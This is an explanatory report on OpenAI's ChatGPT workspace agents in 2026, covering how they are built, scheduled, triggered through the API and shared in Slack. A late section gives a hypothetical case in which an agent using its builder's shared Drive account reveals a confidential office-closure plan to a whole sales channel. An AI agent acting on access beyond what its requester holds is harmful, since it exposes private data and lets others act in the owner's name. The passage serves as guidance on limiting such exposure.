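# ChatGPT Workspace Agents and the Enterprise AI Agent Market in 2026

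## What OpenAI launched in April 2026, and for whom

Workspace agents are AI agents that people in an organisation build inside ChatGPT and share with their colleagues. OpenAI launched them on 22 April 2026 for its business and education customers. A workspace is an organisation's own ChatGPT environment, with its members, settings and administrators. Colleagues can use an agent in ChatGPT or in Slack, the workplace messaging service, and can schedule it to run unattended. The agents run on Codex, which OpenAI first built for programmers. They follow the custom GPT, which let people tailor ChatGPT to a particular job.

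### One report, three ways of producing it

Many offices put out a report every Friday with the week's sales figures, a chart and a paragraph on what changed. An employee who uses a chatbot to help with the report still has to export the figures from the sales system, paste them into the chat, ask for a summary, correct it and copy the result into an email. She repeats these steps every week and has to explain the format each time.

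An automation with fixed steps produces the report without her. Someone programs it in advance to read certain columns at nine o'clock, put them into a template, and send the result to a list of recipients. It runs the same steps every week, so it is easy to check. But if a colleague renames a column, the report fails or comes out wrong, and it will include an explanation for an odd fall in sales only if the programmer foresaw that kind of fall.

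An agent starts from a goal and instructions, and a language model chooses the steps within them. On Friday morning it might fetch the figures, find that one region has filed late, look for the missing numbers in a shared folder, write the paragraph using what it found and ask a manager before sending anything. OpenAI's guide for new users, *Workspace agents* (2026), divides an agent into a trigger that starts it, a process it follows and the tools it can use. OpenAI calls traditional workflows "deterministic" and agents "more probabilistic", because the model interprets what it finds and makes "bounded decisions". Two runs on similar data can therefore take different routes, so somebody still has to read the result. OpenAI recommends agents for work that recurs and has a clear output format, and ordinary chat for brainstorming and one-off questions.

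The line between chatbot and agent is blurrier in practice than in the example. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz et al., 2026), a study by OpenAI staff and business-school researchers working for the company, found that 60.3% of Codex exchanges and 21.9% of ChatGPT exchanges called on an outside tool in one week of June 2026. People therefore often use Codex just for conversation and ChatGPT for more than that.

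Four terms recur wherever companies sell agents, and the Friday report needs most of them:

- An **app** connects ChatGPT to another service, such as Google Drive, so that an agent can read from it or, with permission, change something in it.
- **MCP**, the Model Context Protocol, is an open standard for connecting AI models to tools and data. A company whose sales system has no ready-made app can use it to build its own connection.
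- A **skill** is a reusable set of instructions for one process. Here it might fix which figures belong in the report and how large a change deserves a sentence.
- A **plugin** is an installable package that can hold skills, apps and MCP connections together.

Builders can add apps, skills and their own MCP connections from a single editor, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business*. Plugins came from Codex, where OpenAI added a plugin directory in March 2026, according to the release notes in its *ChatGPT Business*.

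### What custom GPTs could not do for a team

In late 2023, OpenAI introduced custom GPTs, an earlier attempt to let organisations adapt ChatGPT to their own work. Without programming, a user can build one by writing instructions, turning on capabilities such as web search and uploading reference material. OpenAI's *Creating and editing GPTs* lists a limit of 20 files. A personnel department, for example, could upload its handbook and let staff ask the GPT questions.

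Members of a workspace could already share a GPT by link or invitation, but the GPT could not carry corrections from one conversation to the next. A GPT has no saved memory, and OpenAI's *GPTs in ChatGPT* states, "Each conversation starts fresh." If one colleague corrects how a GPT treats refunds in the Friday report, it can make the same mistake for the next colleague until the builder edits its instructions. The builder may not learn of the mistake, because builders cannot see other people's conversations with their GPTs.

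GPTs were also limited in how they connected to other software. A GPT can use either apps or "actions", which are links to outside software that the builder defines, but not both at once. According to OpenAI's guidance, administrators of Enterprise and Edu workspaces could allow or block apps inside GPTs only for the whole workspace, so they could not open a connection to only the finance team. A GPT also responds only when someone writes to it. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches workspace agents* names the shift from individuals to teams as the big change in the new product. That is right about the purpose, though a shared GPT already gave a team a common starting point, but no way to carry work and corrections forward from there.

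### Why a coding agent can write a sales report

Codex first appeared in April 2025 as a command-line tool for programmers. It reads files, writes code, runs it, checks the result and tries again. The same loop works for much office work. To produce the Friday chart, an agent can write a short program that adds up the columns and draws the bars, run it, and fix any errors. Because the program calculates the totals, the language model doesn't have to estimate them.

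VentureBeat's *OpenAI unveils Workspace Agents, a successor to custom GPTs for enterprises* (2026) advised buyers to treat the use of Codex as the most important technical decision. It argued that an agent that can run code can reconcile two sets of records, while a plain language model can only describe how to do it. This slightly overstates the difference from custom GPTs, which could already run calculations and make charts if the builder switched that capability on. Codex added a cloud workspace for each agent, with files, code, tools and memory that the agent can return to on its next run. An agent that reconciles records with code can still pick the wrong column.

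OpenAI was already extending Codex towards general office work before the launch. Six days earlier, OpenAI's *Codex for (almost) everything* (2026) announced that Codex could operate other programs on a user's Mac, schedule future tasks for itself and remember preferences. OpenAI added more than 90 plugins the same day and said that over 3 million developers used Codex each week. VentureBeat concluded that workspace agents "inherit that plumbing". This holds for the general design, but the earlier update was to the Codex desktop app, which operates programs on a user's Mac, while workspace agents run in the cloud.

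Later figures suggest that OpenAI had reason to bet on office workers. In June, OpenAI's *Codex for every role, tool, and workflow* (2026) reported more than 5 million weekly users. About 20% of them worked outside software development, and that group was growing more than three times as fast as developers. Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026) gave much the same numbers, taken from a report that OpenAI had shared with Axios first. These users mostly make reports, spreadsheets, presentations and contracts, according to OpenAI's *Codex for knowledge work*. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* found that their number in organisations had grown 189-fold since August 2025, though a multiple that large usually means the starting number was very small.

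Johnston and colleagues found that 17.3% of users on organisational plans had opened Codex in the previous 28 days, while Codex produced 63.3% of the output tokens that users on those plans generated across Codex and ChatGPT. (Tokens are the small units of text in which AI companies measure what a model reads and writes.) Agents write code and intermediate files that no one reads, so the token share is a better measure of computing than of useful work. All of these numbers come from OpenAI and describe Codex as a whole, without counting workspace agents separately.

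### The announcement

OpenAI's launch post, *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026), described the product as "an evolution of GPTs" that could prepare reports, write code and respond to messages. It gave five examples of agents that OpenAI teams had built for their own use.

| Agent | What it looks at | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Software Reviewer | Employees' requests for software, approved tools, company policy | A recommended next step and, when needed, an IT ticket |
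| Product Feedback Router | Slack, support channels, public forums | Prioritised tickets and a weekly summary |
| Weekly Metrics Reporter | Company data, every Friday | Charts and a written report for the team |
| Lead Outreach Agent | Incoming sales enquiries and the team's scoring rules | Draft emails and updated customer records |
| Third-Party Risk Manager | Suppliers' finances, reputation and exposure to sanctions | A structured report |

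These five jobs are mundane, which seems deliberate. Each recurs, draws on more than one source and produces something a person can check. Three also involve filing tickets or changing customer records in another system, where a mistake can do more harm than a clumsy paragraph. OpenAI described another agent in its accounting department that prepares parts of the month-end close, including journal entries and balance-sheet reconciliations, and attaches the workings for a reviewer. The company said this agent finishes "in minutes" but gave no error rate.

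Most importantly for customers who had invested in custom GPTs, OpenAI said in an editor's note that GPTs would stay available while teams tried the new agents, and that it would "soon" make it easy to convert GPTs into workspace agents. VentureBeat reported a firmer plan, in which OpenAI would withdraw custom GPTs from organisations at a date not yet set and require them to move to workspace agents, while individuals could keep theirs for the foreseeable future. OpenAI later scheduled the retirement of custom GPTs, but with plugins as the replacement.

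OpenAI said it launched the agents because AI had so far helped people "work faster on their own", while much important work depends on "shared context, handoffs, and decisions across teams". It also had commercial reasons. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI subscribers get new ‘workspace agents’ to automate complex tasks across teams* (2026) reported that many in the industry saw Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, as the leader in agents, and quoted Holger Mueller of Constellation Research, who called OpenAI a "fast follower" that had yet to prove its agents were "the real deal". Reworked described the launch as part of a push into business software, under way since 2025, that pitted OpenAI against Google, Anthropic and its former close partner Microsoft. When Codex gained tools for office roles in June, The Next Web interpreted OpenAI's goal as making Codex the default interface for knowledge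 work. OpenAI did not say so, but it had a clear incentive to sell agents, because one that holds a department's procedures, connections and accumulated corrections is much harder to replace with a rival's than an assistant one person uses to draft emails, and OpenAI can charge for the computing an agent uses every Friday whether or not anyone opens ChatGPT that day.

### Who could use them, and when

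OpenAI launched workspace agents on four plans. Business is for smaller companies and teams, and cost $20 per user a month when VentureBeat reported on the launch. Enterprise is for large organisations, at prices that vary by customer, and gives administrators finer control over permissions. Edu is for universities and other educational institutions, and Teachers is for schoolteachers. On Business, Enterprise and Edu, OpenAI does not train its models on customers' data by default. Personal accounts, free or paid, did not get workspace agents.

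OpenAI launched workspace agents on 22 April as a research preview, its label for products it releases while still testing them, and planned to roll them out over several weeks. Agents were on by default in Business workspaces, where employees might find a new Agents tab in the sidebar. In Enterprise workspaces, they were off until an administrator enabled them, and OpenAI told Edu customers the same.

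OpenAI initially excluded Enterprise customers that use Enterprise Key Management, a feature that lets them, rather than OpenAI, control the encryption keys for their stored data. These tend to be the customers with the strictest security rules. OpenAI gave them access to workspace agents on 7 May, again off by default, according to its *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes*.

OpenAI made workspace agents generally available in late May, about a month after the preview began. Its notes for Business list the announcement under 21 May, and its notes for Enterprise and Edu list it under both 21 and 22 May. By then, builders could set safeguards on what an agent may do in each connected app, and administrators could see agents' activity across the workspace. OpenAI also extended the free period, originally due to end on 6 May, into July. The May announcement lists Business, Enterprise and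 Edu but omits Teachers without explanation, as does the banner OpenAI later added to the top of its original launch post.

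## How an agent is built, started and run

The Weekly Metrics Reporter, one of the five agents in OpenAI's launch post, pulls data every Friday, creates charts and shares a written summary. Suppose a sales analyst wants a similar agent for her team, one that reads a workbook of orders in Google Drive, compares the regions, saves a chart to a shared folder and posts a short summary in the team's Slack channel. She can build it without programming, but she has to make about a dozen small decisions, some of which determine whether the report arrives on Friday.

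### Describing the job

The analyst opens Agents in the ChatGPT sidebar, where she finds the agents she has used recently, the ones she has built and a directory of those her colleagues have published. She can pick a template, start with a blank agent or describe what she wants. She can also drop in a file, according to OpenAI, which would suit her if she already keeps notes on how to do the report. Her description might read:

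> Every Friday, read this week's orders in the sales workbook and compare each region with its average for the previous four weeks. Draw one chart. Write a summary of no more than 150 words and explain any change above 10%. If a region has not filed its figures, name it and leave it out of the total. Do not estimate.

OpenAI advises builders to specify an objective, a trigger, a process, the tools, and the conditions for stopping or asking. Those conditions are easy to leave out because an experienced colleague would already know them. Here, the two sentences about missing figures set those conditions.

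ChatGPT replies with a draft plan. Since 28 May it has also asked setup questions along the way, according to OpenAI's release notes. The analyst corrects the plan and selects "Build this agent". The builder then writes the agent's profile and instructions, chooses apps and can generate a skill. OpenAI's *Building workspace agents in ChatGPT to complete repeatable, end-to-end work* (2026), a walkthrough for an agent that prepares sales meetings, tells readers to review these choices before the first test. This review is sensible because the builder is working from a paragraph of text and may well leave out an app or take "this week" to mean the last seven days. Users can also skip the conversation and fill in the settings by hand.

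### Tools, skills and files

The analyst adds Google Drive in the Tools section. She can choose only from the apps her administrators have enabled, and she may have to sign in to some of them. Web search and image generation are separate tools, and she needs neither for this report.

For each app, the analyst decides which actions the agent may take and whether it uses the account of the person running it or one shared account. In OpenAI's walkthrough, the agent can read the calendar but not change it. In SharePoint, Microsoft's document store, it can find files and create briefs, but not share or delete anything. The metrics reporter needs similar permissions to read the workbook and create files in a folder. By default, the agent asks a person for approval before every write action. Some apps let the builder turn this off completely or for particular actions. The default is reassuring during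 testing but becomes awkward when the agent runs with nobody there to approve its actions.

A skill can contain reference material and scripts as well as instructions. The analyst could upload a report she was happy with and ask the builder to base a skill on its sections. She could also include a script that calculates each region's average, so the model does not have to write it again every week. This is probably the simplest way to make the figures comparable from one Friday to the next. OpenAI builds its skills on an open standard, so she could take hers to another company's AI product.

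The agent can also have its own files. OpenAI limits each file to 512 MB and the total to 10 GB per agent. It warns that performance may decline as the collection grows and that a very large collection may stop the agent from running. It recommends splitting long documents, sorting big collections into folders and adding only what the agent needs. For the reporter, that might be a list of sales territories and a style guide. The orders should stay in Drive, because an uploaded copy would not include later orders.

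The analyst also chooses a model and its reasoning effort, which controls how much computation the model spends before it answers. OpenAI added the effort setting in May, along with the option of GPT-5.5. More effort might help with a messy workbook, but a report that mostly adds up columns may not need much. Higher effort generally makes a run slower and uses more tokens, which OpenAI charges for.

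### Testing and publishing

Before publishing, the analyst can run a live test of the agent in Preview, inside the builder. OpenAI's walkthrough includes checking afterwards that the agent saved its files, that the email arrived and that its links open for the recipient. Because the test is live, the analyst would be wise to give the agent a test folder before the team's real one.

OpenAI suggests starting with a few realistic requests, including some with missing or ambiguous information. Good tests would include a week when one region filed late and a workbook with a renamed column. The analyst could also run the agent on a week she has already written up herself and compare the two reports. If hers is better, she can add it to the skill as an example.

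When something goes wrong, she can edit the instructions directly or discuss the mistake in the builder's conversation. OpenAI suggests looking for gaps in the instructions by asking the agent to explain its reasoning. That explanation can also be wrong, so she should rerun the test before trusting the fix.

Selecting Create publishes the agent. Later changes stay in a draft until someone selects Update, so unfinished edits do not affect Friday's report. The analyst can keep the agent private, share it with anyone in the organisation who has the link or, if her administrators allow it, list it in the directory. She can also add a description and starter prompts, which are suggested requests shown beside the agent. OpenAI recommends that the description explain when to use the agent, what information to provide and what to expect back.

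### What happens during a run

At nine o'clock on Friday, a run of the metrics reporter might go like this:

1. ChatGPT starts the published version and gives it the instructions, plus any extra ones that the analyst attached to the schedule.
2. The agent opens the skill for the report and, if memory is on, reads the notes it saved on earlier runs.
3. It requests the workbook through the Drive app, which returns whatever the connected account can open.
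4. In its cloud workspace it writes a short program, or uses the script in the skill, to total the orders and draw the chart. If the program fails because someone renamed a column, the agent can read the error, inspect the headings and try again.
5. It finds that one region has not filed, leaves that region out of the total and writes the summary.
6. It saves the chart in Drive, with approval if the settings require it, and posts the summary in Slack.

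The analyst's computer can be off throughout, because the work happens on OpenAI's servers. The agent can use only what someone has made available to it there, so it cannot open a workbook saved only on the analyst's desktop. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026) lists what the agent can use: its instructions, attached files, memory, connected apps and MCP servers, the context of a Slack channel where it works, and the files it generates.

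A reader can check this run's totals and choice of columns against the workbook, so they deserve more trust than the explanation of why orders fell in the north. That explanation is the hardest part to check, especially if the workbook contains no reasons.

The result may be text in a ChatGPT conversation, a message or file in Slack, or a document, spreadsheet or presentation. Agents have also been able to produce audio since May. For Enterprise and Edu customers, OpenAI logs when a run starts and how it ends, each call to an app, the use of skills, the agent's messages, and anything the agent reads, writes or deletes in memory. An administrator investigating a strange total could therefore check whether the agent had opened the workbook. Builders can see how many runs an agent has had and how many people have used it.

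### What the agent remembers, and for whom

If the builder turns memory on, the agent gets what OpenAI describes as a persistent folder, where it can save notes, drafts and outputs for later runs. In ChatGPT, the agent keeps a separate memory for each user, who can view it from the agent's page. In Slack, it keeps one memory for each channel where the builder has deployed it. OpenAI says the agent does not combine what it learns in ChatGPT with what it learns in Slack.

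Suppose the sales manager uses the reporter in ChatGPT and tells it to leave returned orders out of the total. The agent can remember this for him, but the analyst's totals and the Friday post in Slack will still include returns. If he makes the same correction in the Slack channel, the agent can apply it to later runs there, whoever asks. To change the total everywhere, someone with editing rights has to add the rule to the instructions or the skill.

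At launch, OpenAI said that agents with memory "get better as teams use them", but gave no figures. The claim is plausible for an agent that a team uses in a single Slack channel. In ChatGPT, each person's corrections improve only that person's runs until an editor acts on them, which is closer to the old custom GPT than the claim suggests. This separation does keep one manager's private notes out of a colleague's report.

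OpenAI's guides do not explain how the agent decides what to save in memory, how large the memory folder can grow, or what happens when a saved note contradicts the instructions. It is also unclear which memory a run uses when another program starts it, because the security overview dates from April and covers only ChatGPT and Slack. OpenAI says its usual retention and deletion rules for each organisation apply to agent data, and administrators have been able to see an agent's memory files in their console since May. Given these gaps, the analyst should keep anything that must apply every Friday in the instructions or the skill, and use memory for preferences.

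### Starting a run by hand or on a schedule

A run can start in four ways: from a person in ChatGPT, on a schedule, from a message in Slack, or through a call from another program. In ChatGPT, a colleague can type @ and the agent's name in an ordinary conversation, or open the agent's own page and enter a request. For example, a manager might ask for Wednesday's figures before a meeting. Because the manager is present during the run, the agent can ask which region he means or get his approval before it saves a file.

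For the Friday report, the analyst adds a schedule. She chooses the channel and how often the agent should run, and can add instructions that apply only to those runs. OpenAI says a scheduled run in ChatGPT uses the published version of the agent and acts as the person who created the schedule. So in the sales-meeting example, colleagues who want briefs based on their own calendars must each create a schedule. The metrics reporter needs only one schedule, because everybody reads the same post. If two colleagues each scheduled it, the channel could get two reports.

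Approvals can delay a scheduled run. By default, the agent needs approval before a write action, and the analyst may be unavailable at nine on Friday. OpenAI tells builders to check the first scheduled run for approvals and failed actions before they rely on it. The analyst could let the agent save charts without approval, which is a modest risk if it can write only to one folder, or keep the approval and accept that the chart may be late.

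### Working in a Slack channel

Slack can be a channel, where people message the agent and read its replies, or an app that the agent uses during a run that began elsewhere. The analyst wants it as a channel so her colleagues can ask about the Friday summary where they read it.

In most companies, at least one administrator has to help set up agents in Slack. Using them there requires a paid Slack plan and the ChatGPT Agents app, which a Slack administrator may have to approve, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agents App in Slack*. This app is separate from @ChatGPT, the general assistant that OpenAI brought to Slack and Microsoft Teams in September. ChatGPT Enterprise administrators must also turn on the use of agents in Slack, which is on by default for Business customers.

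The analyst then gives the agent a handle, such as @sales-metrics, which colleagues type to call it. ChatGPT creates each handle as a Slack user group, the feature people normally use to notify a whole team, so it must differ from every other group's name, and the analyst needs permission to create groups. If she lacks it, the builder shows an error with instructions to ask a Slack admin. She must also switch every app the agent uses to a shared account, because Slack cannot pause a run while each person signs in.

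Next she picks the Slack channel and decides whether the agent should reply automatically or only when someone mentions its handle. OpenAI's Slack guide says automatic replies cover "all relevant messages", while its main help article says "every message in the channel". Automatic replies make sense in a help channel where employees ask IT questions. A sales channel has many messages about numbers that don't need a reply from an agent, so the analyst would probably choose mentions only. Automatic replies in a busy channel may also use more credits.

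Since May, an agent mentioned in a thread has been able to answer relevant follow-ups there without another mention, unless the builder turns this off. A colleague can write "@sales-metrics why is the north down?" and then ask "was it the same last year?" underneath. The analyst can write instructions for this channel alone, such as keeping replies under five lines. She sets the Friday schedule in the same channel settings, and the agent posts its results in the channel.

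Setup is easier to get wrong on Slack Enterprise Grid, which large companies often use to join several Slack workspaces under one organisation. An administrator must approve the app for the organisation and then add it to each workspace that will use it. Builders must then connect ChatGPT to a workspace, not to the organisation. According to OpenAI, a connection to the organisation can look valid and still fail when ChatGPT tries to create the handle. Moving an agent to another Slack workspace removes its channels, and the agent will not respond to Slack messages until someone reconnects it.

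### Starting a run from another program

A schedule starts the reporter at nine whether or not the week's orders have arrived. If the company's order system finishes its Friday update at a different time each week, it would be better for that system to start the agent when the data is ready. The order system can do this through OpenAI's API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another.

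The analyst adds an API channel to the agent and gets a trigger ID beginning with "agtch_". Her company also needs an access token, a secret string that identifies the caller. OpenAI's *Authenticate with Workspace Agent access tokens* explains that an administrator must first turn on workspace agents and allow members to create personal tokens. The token works only for workspace agents, and an ordinary key for OpenAI's developer platform cannot replace it. The token's owner must also have access to the agent.

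An engineer then programs the order system to send a request like this one:

```
POST /v1/workspace_agents/agtch_metrics_123/trigger
Authorization: Bearer $AGENT_ACCESS_TOKEN
Content-Type: application/json
Idempotency-Key: orders-2026-12-04
OpenAI-Beta: workspace_agent_runs=v1

{
  "conversation_key": "metrics-2026-12-04",
  "input": "Request orders-2026-12-04. This week's orders are complete. Post the report in the sales channel."
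}
```

Only the "input" field in the body is required, and it holds the message the agent receives. The optional **conversation key** groups related requests. If a corrected set of orders arrives on Friday afternoon, the order system can send the same key as it did that morning, and the agent will continue that conversation. A new key the following week starts a new conversation.

The **idempotency key** prevents duplicate runs. Suppose the order system sends a request and the network fails before the reply arrives. The system has no confirmation that OpenAI received the request, so it sends it again. Without a key, the agent might run twice and post two reports. If both requests have the same key, OpenAI returns the outcome of the original and does not queue another run. The afternoon's corrected orders share a conversation key with the morning's orders, but they need a new idempotency key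 or OpenAI would treat them as a repeat.

If all goes well, the reply looks like this:

```
HTTP/1.1 202 Accepted

{
  "conversation_url": "(link to the conversation in ChatGPT)",
  "agent_trigger_run_id": "apirun_123"
}
```

The code 202 means OpenAI has accepted the request and queued it. The agent may not have started yet, and it may still fail. The link leads to the conversation in ChatGPT, though OpenAI warns that the link field can be empty.

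The order system cannot get the report this way. OpenAI's *Trigger workspace agent runs*, the current reference for developers, still states that the API cannot return the agent's response. The agent has to put its work somewhere else, such as a Slack channel, a document or a ticket, and any program that needs the result must look for it there. OpenAI's *Trigger a Workspace Agent from the API* (2026), a June tutorial, recommends including a unique request ID in the message and having the agent repeat it at the start of its output, so that an engineer can find the output by searching for the ID. The agent's instructions or the message must also name the exact destination, because a run that begins with an API call has no current Slack channel for "post it here" to refer to.

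The order system can at least follow the run's progress. The line beginning "OpenAI-Beta" in the request turns on a test feature that supplies the run ID in the reply. The system can use that ID to ask repeatedly for the run's status, which will be one of five:

- **queued:** OpenAI has accepted the request, but the run has not started.
- **in_progress:** the run is under way.
- **suspended:** the run has paused until a tool responds or something outside it happens.
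- **completed:** the run has finished successfully.
- **failed:** the run has ended in an error.

The June tutorial described a reply with no run ID, so OpenAI appears to have added one later. This is an improvement because an engineer can now tell a slow run from a failed one. But a "completed" status doesn't let the order system check the totals, so someone still has to open Slack and read the report.

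OpenAI recommends other methods when a program needs the finished answer in the reply or needs it quickly, so the API is a poor fit for a website that must answer a customer within seconds. It suits work like the Friday report, where an engineer maintains the connection and the analyst maintains the agent. The analyst can shorten the summary or add a chart without asking anyone to change the order system.

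### Looking after an agent together

A report that a team reads every week should not depend on one person. OpenAI lets the agent's owner invite individual colleagues, or in some workspaces whole groups, with one of two levels of access:

| | Can chat | Can edit | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the agent and view its instructions and tools | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Change instructions, files and supported apps | No | Yes | Yes |
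| Publish new versions | No | Yes | Yes |
| Give others editing rights or change who can find the agent | No | No | Yes |
| Set up channels, custom MCP connections and shared ChatGPT skills | No | No | Yes |
| Delete the agent or transfer ownership | No | No | Yes |

Even colleagues who can only chat with the agent can view its instructions, so the analyst should leave out anything the whole sales team shouldn't read, such as a comment on whose figures need extra checking.

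All editors work on the same draft, but ChatGPT does not merge their changes as Google Docs does. Suppose the analyst is rewriting the rule about missing regions while a colleague updates the list of territories. If the colleague saves first, the analyst sees a "Save conflict" message. Refreshing loads his version and discards her unsaved text, so she needs to copy it elsewhere first to keep it. OpenAI advises editors to coordinate large changes.

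The team can use the version history to review, preview and republish earlier versions of the agent, for example if a new rule produces bad output. Republishing an earlier version does not undo the agent's work, so a bad chart in Drive or a wrong summary in Slack stays there until someone deletes it. OpenAI tells administrators to plan for this before they widely deploy agents that write to other systems.

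Once the agent is live in Slack, only its owner can add or update its apps. Editors can rewrite its instructions, but if it needs a second data source while the owner is on holiday, they cannot add the app. Editors also cannot transfer ownership, so the owner should hand the agent over before she changes jobs. Administrators can open an agent in the builder from their console, and they can unpublish or delete it.

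A colleague with permission to build agents can also duplicate the reporter and adapt the copy, perhaps to report customer support figures. Deleting an agent is permanent.

### When a run fails

Some failures produce an error code that points to a cause. OpenAI lists four for the API:

| Code | Meaning | Suggested fix |
|---|---|---|
| 401 | The token is missing, invalid, expired or of the wrong kind | Create a new workspace agent token |
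| 403 | The token's owner may not use this agent | Share the agent with that person |
| 404 | The trigger does not exist, or the caller cannot see it | Check the trigger ID |
| 409 | The agent or its API channel is not ready to run | Publish the agent and check that the channel is active |

The suggested fix for 409 did not help one customer. In *Workspace Agents API trigger consistently returns HTTP 409*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, an administrator of a ChatGPT Business workspace reported getting this error on every request. The agent was live and worked normally in ChatGPT, including its apps and skills. The error persisted after the administrator created a new token, rebuilt the API channel and sent a minimal message, "Hello world". A new agent failed in the same way. Each attempt appeared in the agent's Activity tab as "Could not complete task", so the requests were evidently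 reaching OpenAI. According to the post, OpenAI's support staff suggested that the feature might not be available to that workspace or that OpenAI had not set up the trigger properly. The administrator could find no setting that controlled either one. The cause is unconfirmed, and one customer's account does not show how common the problem is, but it suggests that a team should send a test request from its own workspace before building anything around the API.

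A report may be missing even when there is no error code. The order system can receive a 202 and record a success while the agent waits for an approval or lacks permission to write to the folder. OpenAI advises engineers to watch for missing output as well as failed requests, and to debug the agent's settings when a request succeeds but nothing appears. An easy check is to paste the same message into Preview. If the agent can't write to the destination there, it won't be able to through the API either.

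OpenAI's own service has also failed at times. On 29 April, a week after launch, OpenAI reported that write actions for some ChatGPT connectors had switched off automatically, according to *Partial Disruption of ChatGPT Workspace Connector Write Actions* (2026), a copy of the notice on the outage tracker IsDown. Administrators could turn the actions back on manually while OpenAI worked on a fix. An affected agent might have read the week's orders but been unable to save the chart.

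Workspace agents had elevated error rates for an hour and 20 minutes on 22 July (Pulsetic, *OpenAI Status · History · Incident #5782*, 2026). An incident on 27 August lasted four hours and 14 minutes and also affected ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's agent for longer tasks (Pulsetic, *OpenAI Status · History · Incident #6762*, 2026). OpenAI classed both as minor. They probably were minor for someone chatting with an agent, who would see the error and could try again later. But OpenAI's instructions for schedules do not mention automatic retries, so a team whose scheduled report fell within those hours might have had to notice it was missing and start the run by hand.

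## Whose permissions an agent uses, and what can go wrong

An agent can finish a task without any error and still use access that the person asking should not have. Whether this can happen depends mainly on which account the agent uses in each connected app.

### End-user and agent-owned accounts

When the metrics reporter opens the workbook of orders, Google Drive checks whether the connected account may read that file. The builder chooses whose account the agent uses for each app. It can be an **end-user account**, which each person who runs the agent connects for themselves, or an **agent-owned account**, which is one connection shared by everyone who runs it.

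| | End-user account | Agent-owned account |
|---|---|---|
| Whose access the app checks | The person running the agent | The shared account, whoever runs the agent |
| Signing in | Each person connects their own account | Nobody signs in during the run |
| Use in Slack | Not possible | Required for every app |
| Typical problem | The run fails because that person lacks access | People reach data they could not open themselves |

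OpenAI's sales-meeting walkthrough uses both kinds of account. The calendar and email apps use end-user accounts, because each salesperson wants briefs on their own meetings. SharePoint uses an agent-owned account, so every brief draws on the same customer documents and is saved to the same folder. Anyone who can run the agent can also use its SharePoint actions, so OpenAI tells the builder to check what the shared account can reach before sharing the agent. In some versions of the builder, this choice is a switch labelled "Use for everyone", which doesn't make clear whose files the agent will use.

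### A manager's Drive in a Slack channel

Suppose the head of sales builds an agent to answer questions about prices and discounts. The price lists are in Google Drive, so she connects her own work account and makes that account agent-owned. Her Drive also holds a plan to close the northern office, which she has shared only with the finance director. She then adds the agent to the sales team's 40-member Slack channel.

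A few days later, a salesman asks, "@sales-help what discounts can we offer in the north next year?" The agent searches Drive for documents about the north. Drive checks the permissions of the head of sales and returns the closure plan along with the price lists. In a reply that all 40 members can read, the agent says that the northern office closes in March, so last year's discounts will no longer apply.

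Drive would have blocked the salesman from opening the plan himself. He asked a reasonable question, and the agent used a document that its account was allowed to open. If the agent could also edit files or send email, colleagues might be able to use it to do those things in the manager's name. OpenAI warns builders about both risks.

Slack cannot pause a run while each person signs in, so the head of sales could not have avoided the problem by choosing end-user accounts. This limitation makes builders more likely to choose the riskier kind of account.

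An agent's sharing settings in ChatGPT may not limit who can use it in Slack. OpenAI's main article says that role-based controls for agents "apply in ChatGPT", while its instructions for large Slack organisations say users can invoke any agent added to one of their Slack workspaces. The safest assumption is that anyone who can post in the agent's channel can use it. OpenAI advises builders who do connect a personal account to keep the agent in a trusted channel of company employees and to limit its actions.

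Its preferred solution is a **service account**, an account that a company sets up for software instead of a person. IT could create one for the sales agent and give it access only to the folder of price lists. The salesman's question would then turn up the price lists and nothing about the closure. The agent would also keep working if the head of sales left and IT closed her account.

A service account helps only if its access is narrow. If IT lets the account read all the company's files, the agent can leak more than it could through the manager's account. Everyone who uses the agent shares the service account's access, so a company that wants to give directors more information than trainees needs separate agents or end-user accounts in ChatGPT.

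### Who may build and publish

Administrators can prevent some of these mistakes by deciding who may create and share agents. OpenAI provides four role permissions for this:

- **Enable agents** lets members browse and run agents.
- **Enable agent building** lets them create, edit and duplicate agents.
- **Enable agent publishing** lets them list agents in the company directory.
- **Enable agent publishing with agent-owned connections** lets them publish agents that use personal or shared connections.

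The last permission is the most dangerous. OpenAI recommends granting it only to people who understand that others may be able to read data or take actions "as the creator". The permission covers both service accounts and personal accounts, so an administrator who wants analysts to publish agents with service accounts must trust them not to connect their personal accounts. Denying everyone the permission would be safer but would probably rule out many of the shared agents that teams want.

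Permissions can also be wider than they look when a member has several roles. OpenAI's *Managing feature access with role-based access control in ChatGPT* explains that ordinary roles add together, so if one role turns publishing off and another turns it on, the member can publish. An administrator who creates a restrictive role for contractors has to check that no contractor also belongs to a group with a more permissive role. Changes can take up to five minutes to apply.

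Smaller companies may not have these choices. OpenAI's article on workspace agents describes role permissions for both Business and Enterprise, but its guide to role-based access control lists only Enterprise, Edu, Healthcare and Teachers. A Business customer should check its settings before relying on custom roles to limit what agents can do.

### Which apps, and what is in them

Administrators also control which apps a builder can connect. OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* says that new apps are generally off by default in Enterprise and Edu workspaces, where administrators can enable them for specific roles. In Business workspaces, apps are on by default, and administrators turn them on or off for everyone.

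For many apps, administrators can allow reading but block writing, or choose individual actions. They can also choose whether ChatGPT enables all new actions an app gains, only those that read, or none. This setting is easy to overlook, and a company might approve an app that can only read files and find a few months later that it can also share them.

Enterprise administrators can also restrict the content of some apps. In Google Drive, they can block whole shared drives and, separately, each person's My Drive. If the head of sales had stored the closure plan in My Drive, blocking My Drive would have kept the plan out of the Slack channel. It would also have blocked any price list she kept there, because the control cannot exclude a single folder or file. In SharePoint, administrators can exclude documents by sensitivity label. Outlook has a similar control for messages, but it does not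 check the labels of attached files.

Administrators can require ChatGPT to ask before it uses an app, and the strictest option covers reading as well as writing. However, OpenAI says these settings apply to ChatGPT conversations, while workspace agents follow the controls their builders set. Choosing "Always ask" for Drive therefore does not make every agent ask before it reads a file.

### Asking before a write action

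By default, an agent needs approval before each write action, which protects well against some errors. For example, a person can stop the metrics reporter if it is about to overwrite the workbook instead of saving a new chart.

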